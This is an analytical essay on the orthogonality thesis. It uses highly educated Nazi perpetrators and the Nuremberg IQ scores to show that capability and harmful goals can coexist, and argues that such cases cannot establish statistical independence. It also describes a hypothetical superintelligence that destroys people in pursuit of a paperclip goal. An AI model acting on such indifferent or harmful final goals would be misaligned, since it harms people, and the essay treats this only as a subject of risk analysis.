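# What educated perpetrators of atrocities show about intelligence and goals: existence proofs and statistical independence

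## What do intelligence and goals mean in this debate, and why do atrocities enter it?

Many people expect that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than any human would also be good. They reason that it would understand that killing people is wrong and so would not do it. A common reply is that capable, highly educated people have planned and organised mass murder. One such person is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. But even a long list of examples cannot show that intelligence has no bearing on goals, though people sometimes take the reply to show this.

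Some people believe that sufficient intelligence would make an AI kind. Fox and Shulman argued against this view in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). They considered three ways it might happen: an AI might find kindness useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these insufficient, or unlikely to occur unless designers worked for them. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, called the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally "surprisingly common", and an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, criticized the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, answers the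 same question with "Probably not", on the grounds that some people do grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but this looks like a fact about those people rather than a law of computer science.

The hopeful view still has some merit. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues against it, but first presents the case that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, and that it would be odd if moral reasoning were the one exception. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the time supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong uses history for the opposite purpose, listing a few scientists who did evil things, including Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who ran Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners. Both sides can cite cases, and it is not obvious how to weigh them.

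### Bostrom's thesis and its terms

The sceptical position is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the widely quoted wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom then restates this as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

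The word "axes" refers to a graph with an agent's intelligence on one axis and its ultimate goal on the other. The thesis is that an agent could exist at almost any point on this graph. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he is claiming only that most combinations are logically possible, and that it could still be hard to give a very intelligent machine the intended goal.

Bostrom admits that the graph has some gaps. A very dim system may not have the memory to hold a complicated set of desires, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong excludes those goals, along with goals so complex that checking them would cripple the agent, and defends the thesis for all other goals. These exceptions have little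 to do with morality, since a wish to harm people is neither especially complicated nor about one's own intelligence.

**Intelligence** has a narrower meaning in this debate than in ordinary speech. Bostrom defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a result. Armstrong would have preferred to call it efficiency, and the test is whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, however it works internally. It is also called "capability". Similarly, a driver who knows the roads, anticipates the traffic and finds a way round a closed bridge is equally skilled whether driving to rob a bank or to visit a friend in hospital.

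Under this definition, someone can be intelligent even if their goals are irrational. A reader may feel that this settles the argument by decree, since many people would say that someone who devotes a brilliant mind to a monstrous or pointless end is, in some important way, not intelligent. Bostrom answers with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is the sense of intelligence that matters here.

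That sense matters for a practical reason. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that defining "intelligent" to exclude machines with absurd goals would not make any such machine less powerful. That seems right, but it also means that the thesis, even if true, does not settle the older philosophical question of whether a fully *rational* or *wise* being would be good.

An agent wants a **final goal** for its own sake and an **instrumental goal** as a step towards something else. Dung's example of an instrumental goal is money, which people want for what it buys. The same activity can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. In the supplement's page *Orthogonality*, one person learns carpentry because they need a table, and a neighbour learns it because they enjoy it. If both find a shop selling good cheap tables, the first person has a reason to stop learning,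 but the neighbour does not.

That difference is why the thesis is about final goals. An agent can easily drop an instrumental goal when it learns that the step does not lead where it thought, and a more intelligent agent will notice this sooner. It is much less clear how new information could lead an agent to drop a final goal. Dung gives the example of a player whose goal is for their football team to win. If the player changed that goal, they might join the opposition, which would be bad for the team, so judged by their current goal, they should keep it. A very intelligent AI with a harmful final goal would usually be in the same position. It might know exactly what morality requires and still have no reason, *given its current goal*, to adopt a different one.

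The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume also separated knowing from wanting. He thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, learning that murder is wrong does not by itself produce a wish to refrain from it. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance if an agent had other desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produced.

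### The men at Wannsee

Perpetrators, meaning people who planned, ordered or carried out an atrocity, enter this debate because they seem to illustrate Hume's separation of reason from desire. Readers have to imagine the strange mind in a thought experiment about an AI that wants only paperclips, but the officials of the Nazi state were real, and their records survive.

On 20 January 1942 fifteen senior German officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to discuss what they called the "Final Solution of the Jewish Question". The memorial museum now in the villa explains, in *The Meeting on January 20, 1942*, that men at a higher political level had already decided to murder the Jews of Europe, and that the conference provided the coordination needed to extend the killing to almost the whole continent. People often say, wrongly, that the decision was made at the conference.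 According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the programme, planned for it to include some 11 million people.

Jasch and Kreutzmüller record in *The Participants* that ten of the fifteen participants in the Wannsee Conference had been to university and eight held doctorates. The memorial's biographies, *The participants of the Wannsee Conference*, identify the eight as Bühler, Freisler, Klopfer, Lange, Leibbrandt, Meyer, Schöngarth and Stuckart. Six of these doctorates were in law. Wilhelm Stuckart had helped draft the Nuremberg Laws against German Jews, and at the conference he proposed the compulsory sterilisation of people of "mixed blood". Rudolf Lange, who had a law doctorate from Jena, had commanded shootings on the outskirts of Riga.

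It is easy to make too much of the figure of eight out of fifteen. Jasch and Kreutzmüller warn that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. They also note that legal training was not unusual among top German officials. A meeting of such officials on an unrelated subject would probably have included many lawyers too.

A doctorate is also not the same as capability. Reinhard Heydrich, who called the Wannsee Conference, had no degree, and the navy had dismissed him when he was a lieutenant. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, never finished his training in engineering. Yet in 1944 his unit in Budapest deported more than 437,000 Jews to Auschwitz and other camps, by the count of the House of the Wannsee Conference. The deportations served mass murder, and they took planning, foresight and the cooperation of many offices. That is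 much better evidence of capability, as Bostrom defines it, than any degree.

What the fifteen men ultimately wanted is harder to say. Some were Nazis from the early 1920s. Others, such as Josef Bühler and Gerhard Klopfer, joined the party only in 1933, once it held power, and Jasch and Kreutzmüller count them among those who joined out of opportunism. Armstrong's draft *General purpose intelligence* mentions people roughly like this, who will organise the logistics of a genocide because it is their job and they want the money. For such an official, the killing may have been an instrumental goal and a career the final one. He is still a counterexample to the idea that intelligent people do not do such things, but he is a less clear example of someone who wanted the atrocity for its own sake, which is what the thesis, strictly read, is about.

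### Two claims that sound alike

The Wannsee example bears on two claims. Here they are in their plainest form:

- Capable minds with harmful goals exist.
- Capability tells us nothing about goals.

The Wannsee Conference is strong evidence that capable minds with harmful goals exist, even allowing for doubts about what some of the men wanted most. If such minds exist, high capability and harmful goals are compatible, which is the compatibility claim. Wannsee does not come close to establishing the second claim, statistical independence, which means that learning how capable an agent is should not change anyone's estimate of how likely it is to have a given goal.

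Imagine two countries. In the first, one person in a hundred would willingly help to organise an atrocity, whatever their level of ability. In the second, the figure is one in a hundred among people of ordinary ability but only one in ten thousand among the most able. If the second country has a million people in that most able group, a hundred of them are potential perpetrators. A historian could therefore write the same book about brilliant murderers in either country, even though ability is unrelated to people's goals in the first, and the most able people in the second are a hundred times less likely than those of ordinary ability to be willing to take part.

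Bostrom's word "orthogonal" may well lead readers who forget his exact wording to think he claimed that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, which is much stronger than what he wrote. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) noted that in statistics the word describes properties that can vary independently of one another. But the blog's step-by-step version of the argument concludes only that any level of intelligence *can* coexist with any type of final goal.

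For some purposes the compatibility claim is enough. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that someone who tries and fails cannot count on the AI deciding to be nice anyway. Neither point depends on how often things go wrong. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. If what is true of people can also be true of machines, a single capable perpetrator is enough to answer an engineer who plans to skip the work on goals because a clever enough machine would sort them out for itself.

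But hardly anyone who has thought about the matter for long defends that engineer's view. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which premise of the argument for AI danger he rejected, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But one can grant that a vicious superintelligence is possible and still think it very unlikely, and examples of Nazi lawyers, however many, cannot settle whether that estimate is right.

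Someone deciding how much money to spend on AI safety, or whether to slow down a project, needs an estimate of that kind. The orthogonality thesis does not supply one. The supplement's *Orthogonality* page says that the thesis leaves open how hard it is to create an AI with a given goal, and that any particular method of making AIs will favour some goals over others. Those goals might be good, since most developers presumably want their machines to be harmless. But Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human values. The estimate has to come from evidence about how people build AIs and what happens when they do.

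Confusing the two claims can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate risk. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people who hear that a hostile AI is possible may come to think it likely or even nearly certain, and so give work on AI more priority than the evidence supports. It still grants that concern makes sense while there is any uncertainty. People can make the opposite mistake if they find that abler people are gentler on average, conclude that capability and goals are not independent, and then relax. The imaginary country with the reassuring statistics still had a hundred very able people willing to organise a massacre, and it would matter a great deal whether one of them was in charge.

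## What does one highly capable perpetrator prove?

The argument from a single perpetrator to the compatibility claim has four steps:

1. This person was highly capable.
2. The same person, at the same time, had harmful goals.
3. So high capability and harmful goals can occur in one mind.
4. So it is false that every highly capable mind has good goals.

Step 3 follows because whatever has happened can happen. Step 4 follows because one exception makes a statement about "every" mind false. This kind of argument is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an actual case. There is almost no room to dispute the logic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute step 1 or step 2, which are claims about history.

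One eighty-two-year-old who finishes a marathon refutes the claim that nobody over eighty can run one, and a second adds nothing to the refutation. A doubter can still fairly ask whether the runner is really eighty-two, whether the course was the full distance, and whether someone else ran part of it. But pointing to all the people over eighty who didn't run does not defend the claim.

One sound example is enough to establish the compatibility claim, even if all the others fail, so someone who denies the claim must find a fault in every example. If ten candidate examples each have an even chance of being sound, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand.

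In practice the doubts may well be related. If every perpetrator acted only on false beliefs, for instance, all ten examples might fail for the same reason, and another hundred of the same kind would not help. A denier therefore does better to look for one objection that covers every case than to dispute individual biographies. The denier can also weaken the claim from "every highly capable mind" to "nearly every". One perpetrator does not refute the weaker claim, which depends on base rates, the shares of whole populations that have a trait.

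### What a sound example needs

An example must first show real capability, and high office alone is poor evidence of it, since people also rise through birth, loyalty or luck. It also matters which kind of intelligence the example shows. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses Müller and Cannon's complaint that the usual argument for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of whatever goal one has. The claim that AI may become superintelligent is about general intelligence, a collection of abilities that at least matches the human level in all relevant respects.

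Human perpetrators are useful examples because an ordinary adult can both pursue a goal and think about whether it is a good one. A chess program may pursue its goal brilliantly with no ability to think about whether the goal is good, but a government minister has that ability. The objection that a murderer must lack a relevant ability, moral insight, depends on what moral insight means. If it means only understanding what morality requires, then the claim that murderers lack it is factual, and the evidence may contradict it. If it also means acting on that understanding, then no murderer can count as highly capable, and the statement that capable minds are good becomes true by definition.

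Evidence of harmful goals has to be about what the person was trying to do. An engineer whose dam bursts and drowns a town has caused a disaster without wanting one. Signed orders, private diaries and choices the person made when they had an alternative are better evidence of goals than a death toll.

Both traits must be present in the same person. Organisations carry out large atrocities, and an organisation can combine the hatred of one dull man with the skills of an able one who gives the killing little thought. The organisation is then both capable and murderous, though perhaps no single member is. The person must also have both traits at the same time. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy until he flew to Scotland in 1941, had lost much of his memory by the time of his trial, so a test he took then is weak evidence of his abilities in office.

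### The intelligence tests at Nuremberg

Historians usually have to judge a perpetrator's ability from his career, but they also have intelligence test scores for the Nazi leaders whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. Gustave Gilbert, a psychologist and American army officer who served in the prison, tested 21 defendants. The indictment had named 24, but according to *Nazi Conspiracy and Aggression*, the judgment as published by the Office of United States Chief of Counsel, Robert Ley killed himself in prison, Gustav Krupp was too ill for trial, and the court tried Martin Bormann in his absence.

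Gilbert tested the defendants with a German adaptation of the 1939 Wechsler-Bellevue scale. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of intelligence research, describes the scale as more suitable for adults than its predecessors, which developed from tasks for Paris schoolchildren. According to The Vintage News (2016), scores from 80 to 119 counted as normal and scores of 128 or more as "very superior", a range that included about 2.2 percent of the population.

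The website Famous Trials gives all 21 scores. They run from 106, for Julius Streicher, who edited the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to 143, for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank. The mean is 128, and twelve of the men scored at least that. These are the six highest:

| Defendant | Position | Score | Outcome at Nuremberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Central bank president, economics minister | 143 | Acquitted |
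| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Reich Commissioner for the Netherlands | 141 | Death sentence |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death sentence |
| Karl Dönitz | Admiral, later head of the navy | 138 | Ten years in prison |
| Franz von Papen | Vice-chancellor, ambassador | 134 | Acquitted |
| Erich Raeder | Head of the navy until 1943 | 134 | Life in prison |

An existence proof needs a case in which the harmful goals are well established, and Schacht's are not, though he is the obvious man to cite. The case against him depended on whether he had known of Hitler's plans for aggressive war. The International Military Tribunal ruled, in a judgment reproduced on the history site PHDN, that the prosecution had not proved this beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittal does not prove that he was innocent, and the Soviet judge called it unfounded in a separate dissenting opinion. A German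 court later convicted Schacht and sentenced him to eight years, but he was free by 1950.

The mean falls only to 126.7 without the three acquitted men (the third was Hans Fritzsche, a radio propagandist). A larger drop would matter little, because an existence proof rests on individuals, not averages. Not every convicted man is a useful example, though. Judges found Hess guilty only on the two counts that concerned aggressive war, and much of the case against the two admirals was about war at sea.

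That leaves Seyss-Inquart and Göring as the best examples near the top. Seyss-Inquart was an Austrian lawyer who governed the occupied Netherlands from 1940. According to the judgment on him, reproduced by TracesOfWar, he first imposed economic restrictions on Jews, then ordered them to register, live in ghettos and wear the Star of David. Finally, at Reinhard Heydrich's suggestion, almost 120,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews were deported to Auschwitz. Seyss-Inquart also took part in the shooting of hostages and sent forced labourers to Germany.

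He argued that others had given the orders, and the judges accepted part of this. He had no control over the army, and the senior SS officer in the country could go over his head to Himmler. He had also opposed some extreme measures. He largely prevented the army from laying waste to the country as it retreated, and he urged the SS to shoot fewer hostages. The judges still called him "a knowing and voluntary participant", in the passage PHDN reprints. The mitigating evidence makes him a better example, since it suggests he could resist a policy when he disliked it enough.

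Göring scored three points lower and had far more power. The International Military Tribunal's *Goering judgment* found him guilty on all four counts. He had created the first concentration camps and run the slave labour programme. In July 1941, less than six months before Heydrich's conference at Wannsee, he issued a decree ordering Himmler and Heydrich to arrange "a complete solution of the Jewish question" across German-controlled Europe.

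There are reasons to doubt the scores. Gilbert had trained in social psychology, and The Paris Review reports that he had little experience of diagnostic testing. He was useful to the prison partly because he spoke German. Jewish Currents quotes the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale on the ink-blot tests that the same prisoners took. He asks how anyone could know what a strange response would be from "a jailed cabinet minister facing a death sentence".

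That worry is more serious for ink blots, where the examiner has to interpret the answers, than for an intelligence test. Fear and boredom are more likely to lower a score than to raise it. Generous marking could have raised some scores, but even with ten points taken off, Seyss-Inquart would have 131 and Göring 128, both still in the top band. Their careers are also evidence. Seyss-Inquart ran an occupied country for years, and Göring directed an air force and much of an economy. Those jobs are closer than any test to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

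The existence proof hardly depends on whether madness explains the perpetrators' actions, because a psychopath who can run a large organisation and does not care whom he kills is still a capable mind with harmful goals. Waxman (2025) reports in *The Real Psychiatrist Who Inspired the Nuremberg Movie* that Douglas Kelley, the army psychiatrist who examined the same prisoners, concluded that they were intelligent opportunists and not mentally disordered. Gilbert disagreed and called Göring an "aggressive psychopath".

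### Did they want the harm, or something else?

Two objections could apply to every perpetrator. The first is that his goals were decent but his beliefs were false. A man who thinks a minority is about to destroy his country, for example, may kill its members to protect people he loves. The second is that he killed only to advance his career, a doubt that also arose about some of the officials at Wannsee. In either case, the harm would not have been his final goal.

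Seyss-Inquart himself claimed to have held a false belief about Auschwitz. He admitted knowing that the trains were going there, but said that people who had been there told him the Jews were comparatively well off, and that he thought they would stay there until resettlement after the war. The Tribunal found this impossible to believe, given the evidence and his position. Göring seems to have understood very well how false beliefs spread. *The Nuremberg Diary* (Gilbert, 1947) records a conversation in which he explained that ordinary people never want war, but that leaders in any country can easily talk them into it by telling them that they are under attack and denouncing the pacifists.

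This evidence does not fully answer the objection. A man could know exactly what happened at Auschwitz and still believe the propaganda about why it was necessary. Baldur von Schirach, the Hitler Youth leader, who scored 130 on an IQ test, traced his antisemitism to an American book he read at seventeen. No court could establish what such men would have wanted if they had believed only true things.

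But the objection is awkward for anyone who expects intelligence to make people good. Their argument was that an intelligent person would discover the truth, including the moral truth, and then act well. If Seyss-Inquart, with a score of 141, a lawyer's training and reports from all over an occupied country, never gave up an absurd and murderous belief, then high intelligence does not guarantee the beliefs that good conduct depends on. He would then no longer be an example of harmful *goals*, but he would still refute the claim that highly capable people always behave well.

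Ambition raises a different problem, because for a perpetrator driven by it, murder is a means to something else. Göring is the clearest case. The Tribunal described his interest in persecuting Jews as "primarily economic": he wanted their property and wanted them out of business life. According to Famous Trials, the prosecution quoted him as wishing that 200 Jews had been killed rather than so much valuable property destroyed. The Jewish Journal, quoting Dimsdale's book *Anatomy of Malice*, reports that Gilbert diagnosed him as a man with an "insatiable lust for power, titles, wealth, food and ostentatious display".

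Whether Göring counts as an example depends on what "harmful goals" means. He is a poor example if it means wanting people to suffer or die for its own sake. He easily fits if it means having final goals that lead a person to do great harm knowingly, without caring about anything else enough to stop. His desire for money and rank was ordinary, but he lacked enough concern for the people in his way, and his intelligence did not give him that concern.

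This broader version survives the objection from ambition and is also close to what people worry about in AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is critical of the orthogonality thesis, retells Bostrom's story of a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people included. The machine kills people because they are made of material it can use and their survival is not among its goals, not because it hates them.

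Some defendants may fit the narrow reading too. In the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of German Major War Criminals*, the judges found that Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, who scored 129, served Hitler so willingly because Hitler's plans "coincided with his own ideas". Gilbert, the psychologist, saw him as a confused opportunist. They observed the same man over the same months and still disagreed, so it seems unwise to rest much on any claim about what he wanted for its own sake.

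### How far the case reaches

On Bostrom's graph of intelligence against final goals, Seyss-Inquart and Göring each occupy one point. According to the orthogonality thesis, minds could exist at nearly every point, including minds that care only about paperclips or grains of sand. The two men provide no evidence about minds like those, because they seem to have wanted power, wealth, rank and victory for their own side, as a great many people do.

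*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what the organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Göring is not a counterexample, because a clever man who uses his abilities to get rich and powerful is roughly what one would expect if intelligence evolved to serve such needs. The perpetrators refute the view that intelligence brings goodness, but a critic can accept that and still deny that a highly intelligent mind could care only about paperclips.

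A single case also shows only that one level of intelligence and one final goal occurred together in one environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any environment, from a weak one, that each such pair is possible in some environment. Seyss-Inquart's environment was Nazi Germany, which rewarded cruelty with promotion. In a quieter time he might have remained a lawyer.

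The Nuremberg scores also cannot show how common such people are, because the Allies chose the defendants for their offices and alleged crimes, and nobody looked for equally able people who had refused to take part. The same caution applies to machines. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) accepts that a paperclip-maximising machine could exist, but adds that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that anyone will.

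The highest score among the convicted men was 141, which is very high but well within the human range. The Nuremberg records therefore don't refute the view that minds become good only at a level of intelligence far above any human's.

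## What would show that capability and goals are statistically independent?

One capable perpetrator is enough to establish the compatibility claim. Statistical independence is a claim about proportions, and no single biography contains a proportion. In symbols, the claim is

P(harmful | capable) = P(harmful)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that an agent has harmful goals, given that it is capable. The right side is the same probability before anyone knows how capable it is. If the two are equal, learning that an agent has harmful goals also should not change an estimate of its ability. An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is whether the share of the population with both traits equals the share with one multiplied by the share with the other.

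Capability and harmful goals are statistically independent only if capable people are exactly as likely as average to have harmful goals. Any difference in either direction, whether slight or a factor of a thousand, would be dependence, so independence is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

### Two weaker claims

Independence requires more than a positive probability for every combination of traits, though people sometimes take it to mean only that. In the imaginary country where the most able people were a hundred times less likely than others to help organise an atrocity, every combination occurred, but ability and participation were not independent.

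Zero correlation is closer to independence, but it is also weaker. A correlation measures how far one quantity tends to rise or fall in a straight line as another rises. Suppose a psychologist gives people a score of −1 for harmful goals, 0 for indifference to others and +1 for benevolence, with these results:

| | Harmful (−1) | Indifferent (0) | Benevolent (+1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
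| Ordinary ability | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| High ability | 2% | 96% | 2% | 0 |

The average is the same in both groups, so the correlation between ability and benevolence is zero. Yet an able person is ten times less likely to have harmful goals. A psychologist who calculated only the correlation would miss this completely. (It takes a trait with at least three values to produce such a case. For two yes-or-no traits, zero correlation and independence are the same thing.)

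The able people in this example also show convergence, the tendency of more capable agents to share a small set of goals. Nearly all of them are indifferent to others, though they are no kinder on average than anyone else. Able people might instead be somewhat kinder on average while their goals stayed as varied as everyone else's. Both patterns are forms of statistical dependence. Convergence makes a capable agent's goals easier to predict, whether or not those goals are good. A correlation between ability and kindness makes any given capable agent more likely to be kind, but still leaves many exceptions.

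### Three worlds with capable perpetrators in them

Imagine a population of 1,000,000 people. Of these, 10,000 are highly capable and 20,000 have harmful goals. These totals do not settle how many people are both. If the traits are independent, 2 percent of the capable people have harmful goals, as in the whole population, and the numbers come out like this:

| | Harmful goals | No harmful goals | Total |
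|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two other worlds have the same totals as this independent world. In the gentle world, capable people are a tenth as likely as the average person to have harmful goals, and in the harsh world they are twice as likely.

| | Independent world | Gentle world | Harsh world |
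|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, harmful goals | 200 | 20 | 400 |
| Capable, no harmful goals | 9,800 | 9,980 | 9,600 |
| Everyone else, harmful goals | 19,800 | 19,980 | 19,600 |
| Everyone else, no harmful goals | 970,200 | 970,020 | 970,400 |
| Share of capable people with harmful goals | 2% | 0.2% | 4% |

Suppose a writer searches for an example of a capable person with harmful goals. A thorough search will succeed in all three worlds, so its success is no evidence for one over another. A careless search provides little more evidence. If the writer has only a one-in-ten chance of noticing each such person, the search still succeeds 88 percent of the time in the gentle world and practically always in the other two. Success then favours independence over the gentle world by only about 1.14 to 1.

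As the existence proof already showed, the search does rule out a world in which no capable person has harmful goals, because it could never succeed in such a world.

A long list of names can show a little more. Thirty well-checked names would rule out the gentle world, which has only twenty such people. But any list that could be compiled in the independent world could also be compiled in the harsh world, as could longer ones. To establish independence, someone would also need to know that the list isn't missing many cases and how many capable people there are altogether, neither of which a list of perpetrators can show.

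If someone instead picks a capable person at random, without knowing their goals, the chance that the person has harmful goals is 2 percent in the independent world, 0.2 percent in the gentle world and 4 percent in the harsh world. Drawing one person with harmful goals therefore favours independence over the gentle world by 10 to 1.

But it also favours the harsh world over independence by 2 to 1. Here is what happens to someone who started out thinking the three worlds equally likely:

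| | Independent world | Gentle world | Harsh world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thorough search succeeds | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Chance that a random capable person has harmful goals | 2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Probability of this world before the draw | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability of this world after the draw | 32% | 3% | 65% |

If a perpetrator is chosen properly at random, it becomes very unlikely that ability makes people much gentler. But even this evidence doesn't make it any more likely that ability and goals are independent.

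A larger sample could distinguish the three worlds. Among 1,000 randomly chosen capable people, we would expect about 20 to have harmful goals in the independent world, 2 in the gentle world and 40 in the harsh world. Counting exactly 20 would favour independence over the harsh world by more than 500 to 1, and over the gentle world by far more.

Even this would not prove strict independence. With 20 cases in 1,000, the true share among capable people could easily be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. The researcher could conclude that any dependence is modest, but no finite sample can show that it is exactly zero. The comparison also works only because the example assumes that 2 percent of the whole population have harmful goals. A real researcher would have to measure that share too, by studying people who are not especially capable.

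### Why the way of finding a case matters

The same man, with the same crimes and test score, can be strong evidence if he turns up at random and almost none if somebody went looking for him. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, explains the principle with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A net with six-inch holes brings up only fish longer than six inches, even if the lake also holds smaller ones, so the catch is not evidence that all the fish in the lake are that long.

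Bradley then works through a case with exact probabilities. A coin toss decides whether an urn contains one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. A small ball comes out through a hole in the urn. If the hole lets only small balls through, this is evidence for two balls, because the chance that the urn contains at least one small ball is 3/4 with two balls and 1/2 with one. If the hole lets any ball through, the chance of seeing a small one is 1/2 either way, so the observation is no evidence about the number of balls.

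A writer who searches for capable perpetrators is selecting only people of that kind. By Bradley's reasoning, finding one is some evidence that the population is big enough to contain such a person, since a country of a million is more likely to have one than a village is. It isn't much evidence about what share of capable people are perpetrators.

The same problem arises when someone else chooses the evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a coin that is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. What this shows depends on why the speaker reported those flips. If the speaker chose those three before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven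 flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

Both sides in the debate about AI choose their historical cases in this way, and both may be telling the truth. A listener who doesn't know how many cases each side passed over can't infer a proportion from either list, or from the two combined. Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument, since selecting a fact doesn't make it false. Göring is still a counterexample to "every capable mind is good", even if somebody chose him to make that point.

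Political scientists have had the same trouble. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) describes scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew so fast. They usually studied a few successes: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow.

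Geddes pointed out that studying only fast-growing countries yields half the necessary information, because slow-growing countries might have repressed their workers just as much. Geddes then scored a wide range of developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The relation between repression and growth disappeared in this wider sample, with repression accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in growth and the slope slightly negative.

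Someone makes the same mistake if they learn that eight of the fifteen men at Wannsee held doctorates and conclude that education draws people towards atrocity. They have looked only at perpetrators, who all fall in the "harmful goals" column of the table. A collection of *capable* perpetrators is narrower still, since it comes from only one of the four cells. Geddes recommends first deciding which cases the claim is about, then studying all of them or a random sample.

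### The same comparison with bell curves

Ability and the wish to do harm both come in degrees, so a yes-or-no table is rather crude. Suppose instead that everyone has a score for each, and that both scores follow a bell curve. A score more than two standard deviations above the average puts someone in the top 2.3 percent, about the same as the "very superior" band on the test Gilbert gave at Nuremberg.

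Now suppose the correlation between the two scores is −0.5, so that more capable people are clearly less harmful on average. I invented this number, and the true one has to come from measuring people. A correlation of −0.5 would be strong by the standards of psychology, and many people would take it as proof that intelligence makes people good.

On a graph of such scores, the dots form a sloping ellipse. *Why the tails come apart*, an online essay about extremes, uses this shape to explain why the baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest are not quite the fastest over the plate, although the two speeds are closely correlated. Because the ends of the ellipse are rounded, the highest value on one measure usually goes with a less extreme value on the other. If ability and harmfulness are negatively correlated, the ellipse slopes down from less able, more harmful people to more able, less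 harmful ones. Very few people are then in the corner for those who are extremely able and extremely harmful, but it is not empty, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero.

Here is how many people would be in that corner, more than two standard deviations up on both scores:

| Correlation | Per million people | Among eight billion people | Share of the most able who are also among the most harmful |
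|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | about 520 | about 4 million | 1 in 44 |
| −0.2 | about 130 | about 1 million | 1 in 170 |
| −0.5 | about 3 | some 25,000 | 1 in 7,000 |

With a correlation of −0.5, the most able people are about 160 times less likely to be among the most harmful than they would be under independence. Yet there would still be roughly 25,000 people in both groups. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* similarly argues that, among eight billion people, rare things happen often enough that extreme outliers could fill all the news coverage.

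A growing list of examples doesn't help much to show independence either. In *Summer of the Shark*, Scott Aaronson observes that an apparent trend can come entirely from people looking hard for something, even as it becomes less common. If writers on AI can name more brilliant murderers now than they could twenty years ago, the most likely reason is that more of them have been looking.

The exact figures are rough, since they assume the bell curve holds far from the average, where real traits often depart from it. The correlation of −0.2 in the middle row is weak and would be hard to notice among one's acquaintances, but it still cuts the number of people in the corner to about a quarter of what independence would give.

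### Harmful in what way, and among whom?

Goals don't really fit on the single scale from kind to harmful that the bell curves relied on. One person wants revenge, another wants to conquer a province, and a third wants money and does not mind who gets hurt. To measure a correlation, a researcher has to rank these goals, and the result can depend on the ranking. Suppose that able people with harmful goals tend to want conquest and less able ones tend to want revenge. Ability may then go with more harm if the score counts likely victims, but with less if it measures malice.

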